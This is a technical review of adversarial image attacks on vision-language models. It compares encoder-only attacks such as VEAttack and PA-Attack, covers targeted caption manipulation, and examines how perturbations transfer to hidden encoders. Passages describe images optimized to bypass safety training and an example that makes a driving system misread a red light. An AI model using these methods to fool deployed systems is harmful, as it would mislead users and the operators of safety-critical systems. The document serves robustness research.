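The first encoder-only attacks on multimodal models targeted the class token. One version of AttackVLM (Zhao et al., 2023) lowers the similarity between the class tokens of the clean and altered images. The class token was a natural target because CLIP's training matches it with captions and a single vector is easy to work with. But LLaVA's language model receives the patch tokens, not the class token. Attacking the class token disturbs the patch tokens only as a side effect, through the pixels and layers they share.

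Mei and colleagues derive a bound on this side effect. For an encoder with n patches:

change in patch tokens / change in class token ≤ about 3/√n

A simple estimate assumes that the class token draws equally on all n patches, so each contributes about 1/n of it. A disturbance of size 1 in the class token then comes with a change of at most about 3/n in each patch token. Together, these n changes have a length of at most about √n × 3/n, or 3/√n, which is about 0.19 for 256 patches. By this estimate, an attack on the class token disturbs the language model's input less than a fifth as much as an equally large attack on the patch tokens. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 patches, which lowers the bound to 0.125.

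The proof relies on strong assumptions. It covers a single attention layer with nearly uniform attention weights and assumes that earlier layers don't change the size of the disturbance. The constant 3 is 2σ + σ² with σ close to 1, where σ is the largest factor by which one of the layer's matrices can stretch a vector. Mei and colleagues measured σ at 1.23, which raises the constant to about 4 and the bound for 256 patches to 0.25. The proof also assumes that both attacks disturb their respective targets by the same amount, but an attacker's budget limits changes to pixels, not to features.

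The experiment by Mei and colleagues is better evidence. They attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B in three ways, using the same loss function each time and changing only the tokens in it. Besides captions and VQAv2, they used POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image. The POPE score penalizes both missed and invented objects.

| Tokens in the loss | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 | POPE, 2/255 | POPE, 4/255 |
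|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 115.5 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Class token | 43.6 | 25.5 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 69.4 | 59.1 |
| Both | 22.0 | 10.5 | 46.4 | 42.0 | 59.2 | 46.0 |
| Patch tokens | 10.8 | 7.1 | 42.9 | 38.4 | 47.5 | 42.8 |

Patch tokens are the better target in every column. Adding the class token to the loss weakens the attack, presumably because part of the perturbation budget goes to a vector that LLaVA discards. Still, the class-token attack removes 62 percent of the caption score at 2/255, so its side effect on the patch tokens is considerable.

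Because of self-attention, the patch token at a dog's position also carries information about the park around it. This makes it harder for an attacker to change the dog and leave the rest of the image alone by targeting patch tokens. *V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang et al., 2026) therefore targets the value features inside the encoder, which are the vectors that each attention layer computes before it mixes them.

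### Which distance to use

The choice of distance measure matters even more than the choice of tokens. Mei and colleagues compared three distance measures on the patch tokens of the same model.

| Distance | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 46.9 | 39.6 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| K-L divergence | 70.0 | 34.3 | 59.4 | 33.2 |
| Cosine similarity | 10.8 | 7.1 | 42.9 | 38.4 |

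Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, while Euclidean distance also depends on their lengths. An attack can increase Euclidean distance by stretching the features without turning them, or by making very large changes in a few dimensions. Mei and colleagues suggest that the projector may be insensitive to those dimensions. Cosine similarity is not always the best choice. On VQAv2 at 4/255, K-L divergence, which compares the features as if they were probability distributions, does more damage.

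The objection to Euclidean distance is weaker for a targeted attack like that of Zini and colleagues, because the image's embedding can reach a target point only by matching both its angle and its length. An untargeted attack only has to move the embedding away from a point, so it can increase the distance by moving in a useless direction.

This also complicates another VEAttack result. On twelve image-classification datasets, where CLIP classifies images using the class token, VEAttack's attack on patch tokens lowered average accuracy from 58.8 to 7.3 percent at ε = 4/255. An attack on the class token lowered it only to 12.3 percent. The class-token attack used Euclidean distance, which alone may explain why it was weaker even though classification depends on that token.

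### How much damage VEAttack does

For their main results, Mei and colleagues attacked OpenFlamingo-9B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, on 500 randomly chosen images per dataset. The averages over the three models at ε = 4/255 are:

| Attack | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104.8 | 71.6 | 33.3 | 66.2 |
| MIX.Attack | 47.0 | 28.7 | 15.9 | 50.6 |
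| AttackVLM, class token | 21.2 | 17.1 | 11.2 | 45.0 |
| VT-Attack | 18.0 | 13.6 | 10.2 | 26.5 |
| VEAttack | 5.8 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 36.3 |

VEAttack reduces the average COCO score by 94.5 percent, leaving it not far above 3, the score for a human caption of the wrong image. It reduces TextVQA accuracy by 75.7 percent. The clean scores come from the full datasets and the attacked scores from 500 images, but sampling error could not explain drops this large.

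When APGD attacks the full model, LLaVA's captions often still get the setting or the activity right. In the examples Mei and colleagues show, VEAttack makes LLaVA describe food or a game controller that has nothing to do with the photograph.

VT-Attack lowers accuracy on VQAv2 more than VEAttack does, but it uses ten times as many steps. The gap is widest on the two LLaVA models, where accuracy is about 21 percent after VT-Attack and about 38 percent after VEAttack. Accuracy can therefore fall below the level that VEAttack leaves. One possible explanation is that VEAttack mostly removes information and leaves the model to guess from the question, while VT-Attack also pushes it towards wrong guesses.

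Ten steps of VEAttack reduce performance by 84.4 percent. On LLaVA, all ten together take less than half the compute of one step of an attack on the full model.

The three models use different language models but the same type of encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14. These results are therefore good evidence that the attack does not depend on the language model, but they provide much less evidence about other encoders.

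### Does the disturbance have to reach the language model?

Mei and colleagues also offer a proof that it does. Suppose the projector is a single matrix W, as in the original LLaVA. If the attack changes the features by Δz, the input to the language model changes by Δz × W. A matrix stretches or shrinks vectors by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its singular values. If σ_min is the smallest, then:

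change in the language model's input ≥ σ_min × change in the features

If the projection layer's smallest singular value, σ_min, is above zero, the layer cannot completely cancel a change in the vision encoder's features. Mei and colleagues report a σ_min of 0.597 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so any change should keep at least 59.7 percent of its size after passing through the layer.

But the two-layer projector that Liu and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 has a nonlinear function between its two matrices, so 0.597 can describe only one of them. The function turns strongly negative values into numbers close to zero, so two inputs that differ only in such values come out almost the same, and the proof no longer guarantees anything. In practice, a disturbance is unlikely to vanish this way, because the first matrix expands each token from 1,024 numbers to 4,096. Even if the function reduced half of them to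 nearly zero, the rest would normally be enough to tell two inputs apart. Mei and colleagues also measured the change on both sides of the projector and found that the two grew together as the budget increased.

The guarantee does not hold for projectors that compress their input. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 use a Q-Former, a small transformer that extracts a fixed number of tokens from the encoder's output. In BLIP-2 it turns 257 encoder tokens into 32. A map from a large space into a much smaller one must send some different inputs to the same output, so some disturbances to the encoder's output leave the Q-Former's output unchanged.

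Zhang and colleagues found that a Q-Former makes a model less safe when the attacker takes it into account. They ran 20-step attacks at ε = 8/255 on 2,000 image–question pairs from VQAv2, using four versions of InstructBLIP and eight of LLaVA. They compared a loss that measured the change in the encoder's output with one that measured the change in the projector's output. The two worked about equally well on LLaVA, but on InstructBLIP, whose projector is a Q-Former, attacking the projector's output did substantially more damage. The likely reason is that a loss on the encoder's output uses part of the perturbation budget on changes that the Q-Former discards.

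The attacker does not need the victim's own Q-Former for this attack, and can instead use one from a related model or train one from scratch with a different language model. The number of tokens does not seem to explain the Q-Former's vulnerability, because LLaVA-style projectors stayed as robust when pooling reduced their output to a similar number. *QAVA* (2025) also targets the output of the module between encoder and language model. QAVA's effectiveness seems to depend on the type of projector, since Mei and colleagues found that it lowered LLaVA's COCO score only to 79.9, while VEAttack lowered it to 7.1.

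An attack on the encoder alone still works on a model with a Q-Former. At ε = 8/255, VEAttack cut MiniGPT-4's caption score from 94 to between 10 and 14. The class-token attack lowered the score about as much, which makes sense because this Q-Former reads the class token along with the patches.

The singular values inside the language model suggest a different explanation for the damage. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues examined the matrices outside the attention layers in three models and found that 12 to 28 percent had a smallest singular value below 0.001. A guarantee like that of Mei and colleagues would quickly shrink to almost nothing when carried through such layers. Yet when Krishnamurthy Ramanaik's team ran an ordinary full-model attack, the altered features in some layers drifted towards the directions with these very small singular values, even though no term in the attack's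 loss rewarded this.

A disturbance in weak directions, which a layer suppresses, can still do harm because the attack also removes the original signal. If the altered features lie mostly in those directions, the layer's output is close to zero and the information about the image is lost. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues then built an attack that pushes features into weak directions. On Qwen2.5-VL, it worked best when the loss had no other term, while pushing features into the strongest directions did little harm. The evidence is limited to full-model attacks on 100 images per setting, but it suggests that how much of the clean signal an attack destroys may matter more than how much disturbance gets through.

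### Why a changed input can leave the answer unchanged

Even a perfect guarantee about the language model's input would not establish whether the answer changes. The bound of Mei and colleagues has no threshold beyond which the answer must change. It also applies to random noise, which changes the features, yet models routinely tolerate faint noise.

Answers survive partly because the patch tokens are redundant. In *PA-Attack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed half of the patch tokens from clean images, and LLaVA kept much of its performance. Many patches are also irrelevant to the question. In their grounding-driven attack, Zhang and colleagues give the example that perturbing background grass has little effect on what the model reports about the object in front of it.

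An attack may also fail because the language model does not need the image. Asked for the colour of a zebra, the model can answer "black and white" however scrambled the features are, and the PA-Attack experiments found failures of this kind. The VEAttack experiments found a similar pattern in LLaVA's attention weights, which averaged 0.47 for the instruction and 0.08 for the image when the model answered questions, and 0.35 and 0.10 when it wrote captions. The difference for the image is small, and attention weights are only a rough guide to what a model uses, but they are consistent with captions being easier to disrupt than answers.

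A larger perturbation budget, ε, strengthens the attack only up to a point. When VEAttack was run on LLaVA-1.5-7B, raising ε from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered the model's VQAv2 score only from 38.4 to 36.3. Moving the features further has little effect if the model has already stopped relying on them.

### Prototypes and attention weights

PA-Attack, which Mei and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, is designed to use the budget more effectively. VEAttack pushes features away from those of the clean image without giving them a target to move toward. Its optimization can concentrate on a few tokens, which leaves parts of the scene intact. In one example, two other attacks changed much of a caption but left "a man is walking" in it, and the model then answered questions about the man correctly.

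The first addition is a destination. The attacker runs the encoder on 3,000 ordinary photographs, sorts them into 20 groups by their features, and averages the features within each group. These averages are the prototypes. For each image, the attacker picks the prototype least similar to it and increases the following quantity for every patch:

−cos(clean feature, altered feature) + cos(altered feature, prototype feature)

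The second addition is a weight for each patch, so that important patches count for more. The attacker bases the weight on how strongly the class token attends to that patch in a middle layer of the encoder, so the class token is useful here even though it is a poor target. The weights depend on attention differing between patches, whereas the earlier proof assumed it was nearly uniform. Because attention shifts as the image changes, PA-Attack recomputes the weights after 50 steps and then runs another 100.

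At ε = 4/255, PA-Attack reduces scores by an average of 75.1 percent over five datasets and the same three models used in VEAttack's main results. VEAttack averages 68.4 percent, but it uses 100 steps while PA-Attack uses 150. A breakdown for LLaVA-1.5-7B gives a fairer comparison. Its figures are score reductions in percent, and the plain encoder attack is VEAttack's.

| Attack | Steps | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
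|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain encoder attack | 100 | 93.8 | 91.9 | 72.8 | 48.4 |
| With attention weights | 100 | 93.7 | 92.6 | 72.3 | 50.9 |
| With prototypes | 100 | 95.5 | 94.8 | 76.3 | 52.2 |
| Plain encoder attack | 150 | 94.8 | 93.7 | 77.9 | 48.8 |
| With both | 150 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 81.1 | 54.4 |
| With both, weights recomputed | 150 | 96.5 | 95.7 | 86.3 | 56.4 |

Averaged over these four datasets, the complete method gains seven points over the 100-step attack, and about two of those points come from the extra steps. The improvement is largest on the two question-answering datasets, where accuracy remained highest after VEAttack. Attention weights alone help little. Prototypes help more, and recomputing the weights adds five points on TextVQA.

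The exact target hardly matters as long as it is generic. Moving the features towards the average of all the guidance photographs, or towards prototypes built from scanned documents, works almost as well as moving them towards the farthest prototype. Moving them towards the single most similar photograph makes the attack much weaker, because it pulls them back towards where they started.

Newer models were more resistant. On Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B, PA-Attack reduced scores by an average of 38 percent and VEAttack by 33 percent, even with 300 steps and a budget of 8/255. The damage varied by task: Qwen3-VL's score for locating objects fell from 35.5 to 9.8, while its accuracy on questions about real-world scenes fell only from 73.3 to 57.0. These tests did not include captioning, where encoder attacks are most effective, so part of the difference from older models may come from the choice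 of tasks. Qwen3-VL also sends the language model features from intermediate encoder layers, which a loss on the final features does not target directly.

### Text as a target

The targeted attack of Zini and colleagues needs a picture of whatever the attacker wants the model to report. *Attacking Gray-Box Large Vision-Language Models with Adaptive SVD-Structured Adversarial Alignment* (ICML 2026) replaces the picture with a sentence. The attacker still takes gradients only through the victim's vision encoder, but moves the image's features towards the meaning of the sentence.

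A target sentence gives the attacker less to match than a target picture, because the encoder turns a picture into a feature vector for every patch, which the attacker can match one by one, and a sentence has no patches. For the image as a whole, the method uses singular value decomposition (the SVD in the paper's title) to find the main directions that the target text's features span, and projects the visual features onto them. For the details, a language model expands the target into several longer descriptions. The method then pairs the visual features with those of the descriptions using optimal transport, a technique for finding the closest overall match between two collections of items.

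## What encoder access lets an attacker control, and what it does not

With encoder access alone, an attacker who alters a photograph of a tank can nearly always make the model miss the tank, and can sometimes make it report a particular other scene, such as an ambulance. Encoder access gives little help to an attacker who wants specific words or actions that no photograph would normally lead to, such as telling the user to reset a password.

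### Misreadings and chosen scenes

Zini and colleagues tested untargeted attacks, which make a model misread an image, and targeted attacks, which make it see a chosen scene, on four open models. They drew 1,000 source images at random from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and paired each with another random image as the target. Most pairs have nothing in common, so the attack might have to make the model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. After 50 attack steps through the encoder, the researchers asked the victim model to describe the altered image in one sentence. Granite-4.0-micro, a small language model, judged whether the attack had worked. A targeted attack succeeded if the description matched the target image's, and an untargeted attack succeeded if it differed from the original image's. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over four runs.

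| Model | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, 0.10 | Targeted, 0.20 | Untargeted, 0.05 | Untargeted, 0.10 | Untargeted, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision | 41.2 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| FastVLM | 26.4 | 27.7 | 29.5 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2 | 20.9 | 25.0 | 93.7 | 97.7 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 93.0 | 95.7 | 97.1 |

Even the smallest of these budgets is more than three times the 4/255 in VEAttack's main results, and many people would notice the largest on a plain background. Yet the extra budget hardly helped, except on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the attack may not have used it. Zini and colleagues name the fast gradient sign method, which moves every value by a full step, but their pseudocode multiplies the step size by the raw gradient. Raw gradients can be tiny, in which case 50 steps would leave most pixels far from a limit of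 0.20.

Phi-3.5-Vision's low targeted rate suggests that the judge seldom accepts unrelated sentences as a match. If it often did, that rate would be well above 2 percent, so most of Granite-Vision's 41 to 47 percent probably reflects real successes. The untargeted figures lack a similar check, because Zini and colleagues do not report how often the judge rates two descriptions as different when only random noise of the same size is added to the image. Noise at 0.20 could change some captions by itself.

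Comparing two sentences also misses a lot. The prompt covers only the main idea, object or action. A model that calls the tank an ambulance might still correctly answer questions about its colour or the trees behind it, but the judge would count the attack as a full success. The judge might also count "a dog on a lawn" and "a puppy playing outside" as different, although both describe the image correctly.

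Zini and colleagues interpret the targeted attack's 2 percent success rate on Phi-3.5-Vision as robustness and suggest studying the model's architecture. That interpretation seems doubtful, since the untargeted attack worked on the same model at least 93 percent of the time. The targeted attack may have matched the wrong features, because models differ in which encoder outputs they make available and the researchers had to adapt their code to each one. Matching features that the language model does not use could still disturb the image enough to spoil a caption, but it would rarely produce the target.

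A small perturbation can make a model produce a caption the attacker chose. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA through the whole model and reached nearly 100 percent targeted success at 4/255. They tested 25 images with three target captions each and ran 10,000 steps per attack, 200 times as many as Zini and colleagues. Because the two studies also attacked different models, we cannot tell how much of the difference in their results comes from using the language model's gradients.

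By matching a target picture, an attacker can at best get the answer the model would give for the real picture, which may not describe it correctly. More optimization steps cannot improve on this, because even if the altered image's features matched the target's exactly, the language model would receive the same input for both and give the same answer.

### Visual changes that do not reach the answer

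In their work on the grounding-driven attack, Zhang and colleagues divide success into two conditions. The perturbation must change the features in the victim's encoder, and those changes must then alter the language model's output. Several studies from 2026 show how often a visual change can fail to alter the output, even without an attack.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit changes the correct count. One pair shows a normal ostrich and an ostrich with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the normal pictures, but in 131 of those cases it gave the same answer for the edited version. An attacker who perfectly copied the features of such an edited picture would therefore usually still get the answer for the normal picture.

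The correct count was often present inside the model. Zhou and colleagues trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read it from the language model's intermediate layers. In about half of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the familiar count, a reliable probe had assigned more than 50 percent probability to the correct count at some earlier layer, but later layers favoured the familiar one.

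The researchers tested which layers affect the answer by taking the model's internal state for an edited picture and inserting it into a run on the normal picture, one layer at a time. Swaps in the early and middle layers barely changed the scores. The effect more than tripled at layer 27, about three quarters of the way through. Even at the last layer, the swap moved the score difference between the two counts by only 0.3 on average, which is consistent with how rarely the edit changed the answer.

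The same team blurred images in seven steps, until object outlines disappeared, and repeated the questions from twelve benchmarks at each step. Qwen2.5-VL-7B never changed its answer on 29 percent of questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 32 percent and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B on 48 percent. Many of these answers were correct. On RePOPE, a corrected version of the POPE yes/no questions, overall accuracy fell from 92.7 to 56.8 percent, but the answers that never changed were 93.3 percent accurate. Some of them may have relied on colours and rough shapes that survive heavy blur. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) also found that severe degradation has little effect on accuracy, but that accuracy drops to near chance without an image, so the models do need the image, though often not much of it.

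Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the part of the image that the question asks about. The model's next-word probabilities hardly changed on 40 to 97 percent of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. For 83 of these questions, a simple classifier used the encoder's output to tell blurred images from unblurred ones with 72 to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model's most likely next word changed on only 2 to 11 percent of those 83 questions.

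The contrast between those figures is less striking than it looks. Genpei Zhang selected the 83 questions because Qwen3-VL's output hardly moved on them, so the selection partly explains the small changes in the answer. A classifier can also detect blur without finding the detail that decides the answer. Blurring the whole image is more useful for judging attacks like VEAttack, which change features across the whole image. On Qwen3-VL-8B, 42 percent of outputs hardly moved under local blur, but only 6 percent did under whole-image blur, so local blur probably understates the effect of such attacks.

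This helps explain why VEAttack damages captions more than answers to questions. A question often narrows the answer to a few options, but when writing a caption, the model has to get the nouns from the image.

Mei and colleagues measured slightly lower attention to the image when LLaVA answers questions, but this finding is weaker evidence for this. They found the pattern after seeing the difference in damage, and they did not change the attention weights to see whether the damage changed too.

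*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) gives another reason for caution about attention, because it shows that a model can attend more to part of an image without using what is there. When asked to transcribe words in images whose spelling had been altered, the model often wrote the expected word, even though it gave up to 2.14 times as much attention to the patches that contained the altered word.

An optimized perturbation could behave differently from ordinary changes such as blur, edited ostrich images and spelling mistakes. Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect under attack in *Corrupted but Correct*. They optimized perturbations at ε = 16/255, first against the encoder alone and then through the whole model, to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe 200 photographs as "A coconut." The word "coconut" appeared in the model's reply for only 38 of them.

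By Arokiaraj and colleagues' measure, the perturbations moved the image features towards "coconut" on average, whether or not the attack succeeded. Inside the language model, this shift persisted for images on which the attack worked but reversed by the final layer for those they classed as resistant. They conclude that the language model decides the outcome, so defending the encoder is probably not enough.

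Their evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The attack seems instead to fail often at the encoder. In 153 of the 162 failures, the encoder stage had already missed its loss threshold. Of the 47 images that passed that stage, 38 produced the word and nine did not.

Another of their results may be a measurement error. After the word "A", the token for "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th among the possible next tokens for all 200 images, both clean and altered. If the image affected the model's predictions, pictures of a truck and a bird should give at least slightly different ranks.

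### Chosen words and behaviour

An attacker with only the encoder can sometimes cause a chosen action by making the system see a chosen scene. If a driving system goes when it sees a green light, the attacker can make a red light look green, using a photograph of a green light to get the target features. No photograph provides target features for "eject", the other answer in NVIDIA's traffic-light example. Some unusual set of features may still produce that word, but the attacker cannot identify it without the language model's weights or many queries to that model.

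Encoder access does not let an attacker freely choose the model's words, but it can still change the model's behaviour when the perceived scene is enough to do so. The 2023 attack by Shayegani and colleagues, for example, bypassed LLaVA's safety training without access to its language model.

Attackers with access to the whole model have much more control. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, used more than 40 open models to test whether images made with that access also work on models the attacker does not have. Using gradients through the whole model, they optimized the images to make models comply with harmful requests, rather than to change what the models report about a scene. Each colour value could take any of its 256 levels, so the attack had far more freedom than one with a small perturbation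 budget.

The attacks succeeded on every model they targeted, and took fewer than 500 steps in the single-model tests. The images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Images optimized against eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for easier targets. They used four models that started from the same encoder, language model and initial projector weights, and differed only in how much extra training data they received. Another language model scored how harmful and useful the replies were. An image optimized against one of the four raised the score on the other three from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 87.5 percent on the model it was optimized against.

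Further training of the same model also weakened the attack. An image optimized against the model after one pass through the training data scored about 40 percent on the model after three passes, compared with about 30 percent without an attack. An image optimized against eight near-copies together scored close to the maximum on a ninth. No attack worked on a model that started from the same weights but whose projector was trained alone first and then together with the language model.

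Few outsiders will have eight near-copies of a commercial product. The results do not show whether a better method would do more, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that transferable attacks may exist. They mention earlier work where an image made other models' output more toxic but did not fully override their safety training.

### What ties a perturbation to one model

The simplest explanation is that a perturbation optimized through a language model relies on the details of that model, while one optimized against the encoder changes what every model with that encoder receives. The second part fits VEAttack's results on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which use the same type of encoder with different language models.

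Two models with the same unmodified encoder compute identical features from the same altered image if they resize it the same way. If the attack works on only one of them, the difference must arise later, in the projector or the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect the projector, because attacks did not transfer between otherwise matching models when only one had its projector trained alone first.

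Schaeffer was also part of the team that followed this up. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, start with two models that give identical outputs but store their features differently:

model 1: output = w · φ

model 2: output = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ)

Here φ is the list of features that model 1 computes from an input, w is the list of weights that turns them into an output, and Q is an invertible matrix. The two Qs cancel, so any change to the input changes both models' outputs equally. If an attacker instead adds δ directly to the features, model 1's output changes by w · δ and model 2's by w · Qδ.

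If Q is a random rotation, an attack that is ideal for model 1 is as likely to push model 2 the wrong way as the right way. The average size of its effect on model 2, as a fraction of its effect on model 1, is about:

√(2 / (π × H))

H is the number of features. When H is 4,096, the width of LLaVA's language model, this comes to roughly 1.2 percent. Real models differ by more than random rotations, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so the figure is only an illustration.

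Gupta and colleagues found more direct evidence in experiments on real models. They compared the internal features that different models compute for the same 100 small images. Just after the projector, no two models had similar features. By the last layer, models with the same language model had similar features again. When the researchers skipped the encoder and the projector and optimized perturbations of the projected features through the language model, the perturbations did transfer to other models.

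Sending gradients through a language model does not seem to tie a perturbation to that model by itself. The projector looks like the larger obstacle. This finding is of little use to an outside attacker, who can submit an image to a product but cannot insert projected features. The experiments covered only models with a separate encoder and projector, and the similarity measures are rough.

The projector may also explain why copying a real picture's features can work on several models. Developers train projectors on features from real pictures, so different projectors should translate those features into roughly the same meaning. There is no particular reason to expect the same for the odd features that a full-model attack can produce. This explanation is an inference from how developers train projectors, and it needs a measurement to confirm it.

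The attacker's goal may matter as much as which components the gradients pass through. Malik and colleagues measured how full-model untargeted attacks change LLaVA's visual features. After the projector, the cosine similarity between the features of clean and altered images was about 0.53, where 1 would mean no change in direction. Adding random noise to the altered images raised the similarity to 0.71, and the model recovered much of its performance. This suggests that much of the damage came from the large shift in visual features, even though the attack's gradients passed through the language model. Other models with the same encoder would also receive the damaged features.

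This makes it risky to compare Schaeffer's results directly with VEAttack's. Schaeffer and colleagues sent gradients through the language model and wanted a change in behaviour that would hold across many prompts. In VEAttack, Mei and colleagues used only the encoder and only wanted the model to be wrong. Either difference could account for much of the gap in transfer.

A cleaner test would use several models with the same frozen encoder but different projectors and language models. Researchers would compute full-model and encoder-only perturbations for the same images at the same budget, first to cause misreadings and then to produce a chosen caption, and try them all on every model. If full-model perturbations for a chosen caption worked just as well on the other models, that would count against the idea that they depend on one model's projector and language model. It would also count against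 the idea if encoder-only perturbations ruined captions on one model but not on another.

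## When the attacker does not know the victim's encoder

Most developers of commercial models keep their vision encoder secret. An attacker who wants to fool such a model with a small perturbation has to compute the perturbation on a public encoder and hope that it also works on the hidden one. Published results range from almost no effect to success on more than 90% of images.

### Two conditions for transfer

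Zhang and colleagues define what transfer requires. The attacker computes δ on a surrogate encoder, and the victim has its own encoder f_V, projector M_V and language model L_V. An untargeted attack transfers if:

L_V(M_V(f_V(image + δ)), prompt) ≠ correct answer

The surrogate does not appear in this formula because, once δ has been computed, its effect depends only on the victim. As before, δ has to change the victim's features, and those changes have to alter the answer. The first condition is now harder to meet because f_V may differ from the surrogate in patch size, training data and weights. An attacker who knows the encoder can check directly whether the features changed. Someone attacking a closed product sees only the answer, so if it stays the same, they cannot tell which condition failed.

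Zhang and colleagues attribute both kinds of failure to models relying on different parts of an image. They ranked the patches of each image by importance to each model and compared the top fifth. The overlap score is the number of patches in both selections divided by the number in at least one. Two random selections of a fifth of the patches would score about 0.11.

| Models compared | Overlap of top fifth | Rank correlation |
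|---|---|---|
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.156 | 0.157 |
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.095 | −0.067 |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.109 | 0.024 |
| LLaVA and a caption-based map | 0.223 | 0.325 |

SigLIP is another public encoder trained on images and captions. Its overlap with the two CLIP models is close to chance, as expected from the argument.

The LLaVA results count against the argument, though. LLaVA contains a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, yet its overlap with CLIP ViT-L/14 is also at chance level. Of the four surrogates that Zhang and colleagues tried on LLaVA, CLIP ViT-L/14 still worked best by a wide margin. Two models can therefore differ in which patches matter and still be vulnerable to the same perturbation, so low overlap is a poor predictor of whether an attack will transfer.

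The caption-based map is more useful. It marks the patches that contribute most to CLIP's match between the image and a short description of it, and its overlap with LLaVA is twice the chance level. Masking those patches removed more of the key words from a model's caption than masking the same number of random patches. The grounding-driven attack puts most of its perturbation budget on those patches, which raised its success rate from 48.8 to 55.4 percent on LLaVA and from 31.2 to 39.0 percent on Qwen2.5-VL. Some of the gain may come from allowing those pixels to change by more than the nominal 8/255.

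### How much the right encoder matters

Mei and colleagues computed VEAttack perturbations on three encoders and tried each set on several models. The encoders were the standard CLIP ViT-L/14 and two robust encoders, TeCoA and FARE, which are versions of CLIP trained further on adversarial images. The table gives caption scores on COCO. The budget was 8/255 for the LLaVA columns and 16/255 for the rest.

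| Encoder attacked | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Perturbations computed on standard CLIP reduce LLaVA's score to just 3.7. The same method lowers Qwen-VL's score by only 5 percent, even with twice the budget. Qwen-VL's encoder is bigG, a much larger CLIP model, so a shared training method was not enough for the attack to transfer. The attack also has little effect on LLaVA with a robust encoder. The rise from 88.3 to 92.2 in the TeCoA column is probably due to the attacked scores being computed on fewer images.

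MiniGPT-4 lies in between. Perturbations from standard CLIP reduced its score from 96.7 to 55.2 at a budget of 16/255, whereas VEAttack on MiniGPT-4's own encoder reduced it to between 10 and 14 at 8/255.

Zhang and colleagues attacked LLaVA using different surrogate encoders. Their attack succeeded on 55.4 percent of images with CLIP ViT-L/14, 36.6 percent with the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16, 34.2 percent with SigLIP and 19.6 percent with DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* reports a similar pattern from a small, preliminary test, with 82 percent success on CLIP and 39 to 52 percent on other encoders.

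An attack built on a close variant of the victim's encoder may succeed much less often than one built on the exact encoder. With CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate, the grounding-driven attack succeeded on 99.8 percent of images for OpenFlamingo but only 55.4 percent for LLaVA. Zhang and colleagues list the same encoder for both models, but LLaVA-1.5 uses a version that OpenAI trained further on 336-pixel images. If the surrogate was the ordinary 224-pixel version, its weights differ from those of LLaVA's encoder, and it divides the image into a different grid.

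Attacking a full surrogate model does not solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues ran Schlarmann and Hein's attack on the whole of BLIP-2. It succeeded on 84.4 percent of images against BLIP-2, but on only 23 to 28 percent against LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL. The grounding-driven attack succeeded more often on all four of those models and took 10 seconds per image instead of 28.

### Why robust encoders make better surrogates

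In tests by Mei and colleagues, perturbations made using FARE, a version of CLIP trained to resist attacks, reduced MiniGPT-4's score by 91 percent, while those made using standard CLIP reduced it by 43 percent. On Qwen-VL, the reductions were 27 and 5 percent. The FARE perturbations even did more damage to LLaVA with standard CLIP than to LLaVA with FARE, the encoder they were designed to attack. Mei and colleagues compare this to a Möbius band, because the training that protects a model also gives attackers a better surrogate.

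Their explanation is that robust training teaches an encoder to ignore faint, noise-like patterns. An attacker who optimizes against standard CLIP can use such patterns because CLIP reacts strongly to them, but another encoder may not react at all. These patterns have little effect on FARE, so an attacker who optimizes against it has to change what the image appears to show, and other encoders respond to those changes too.

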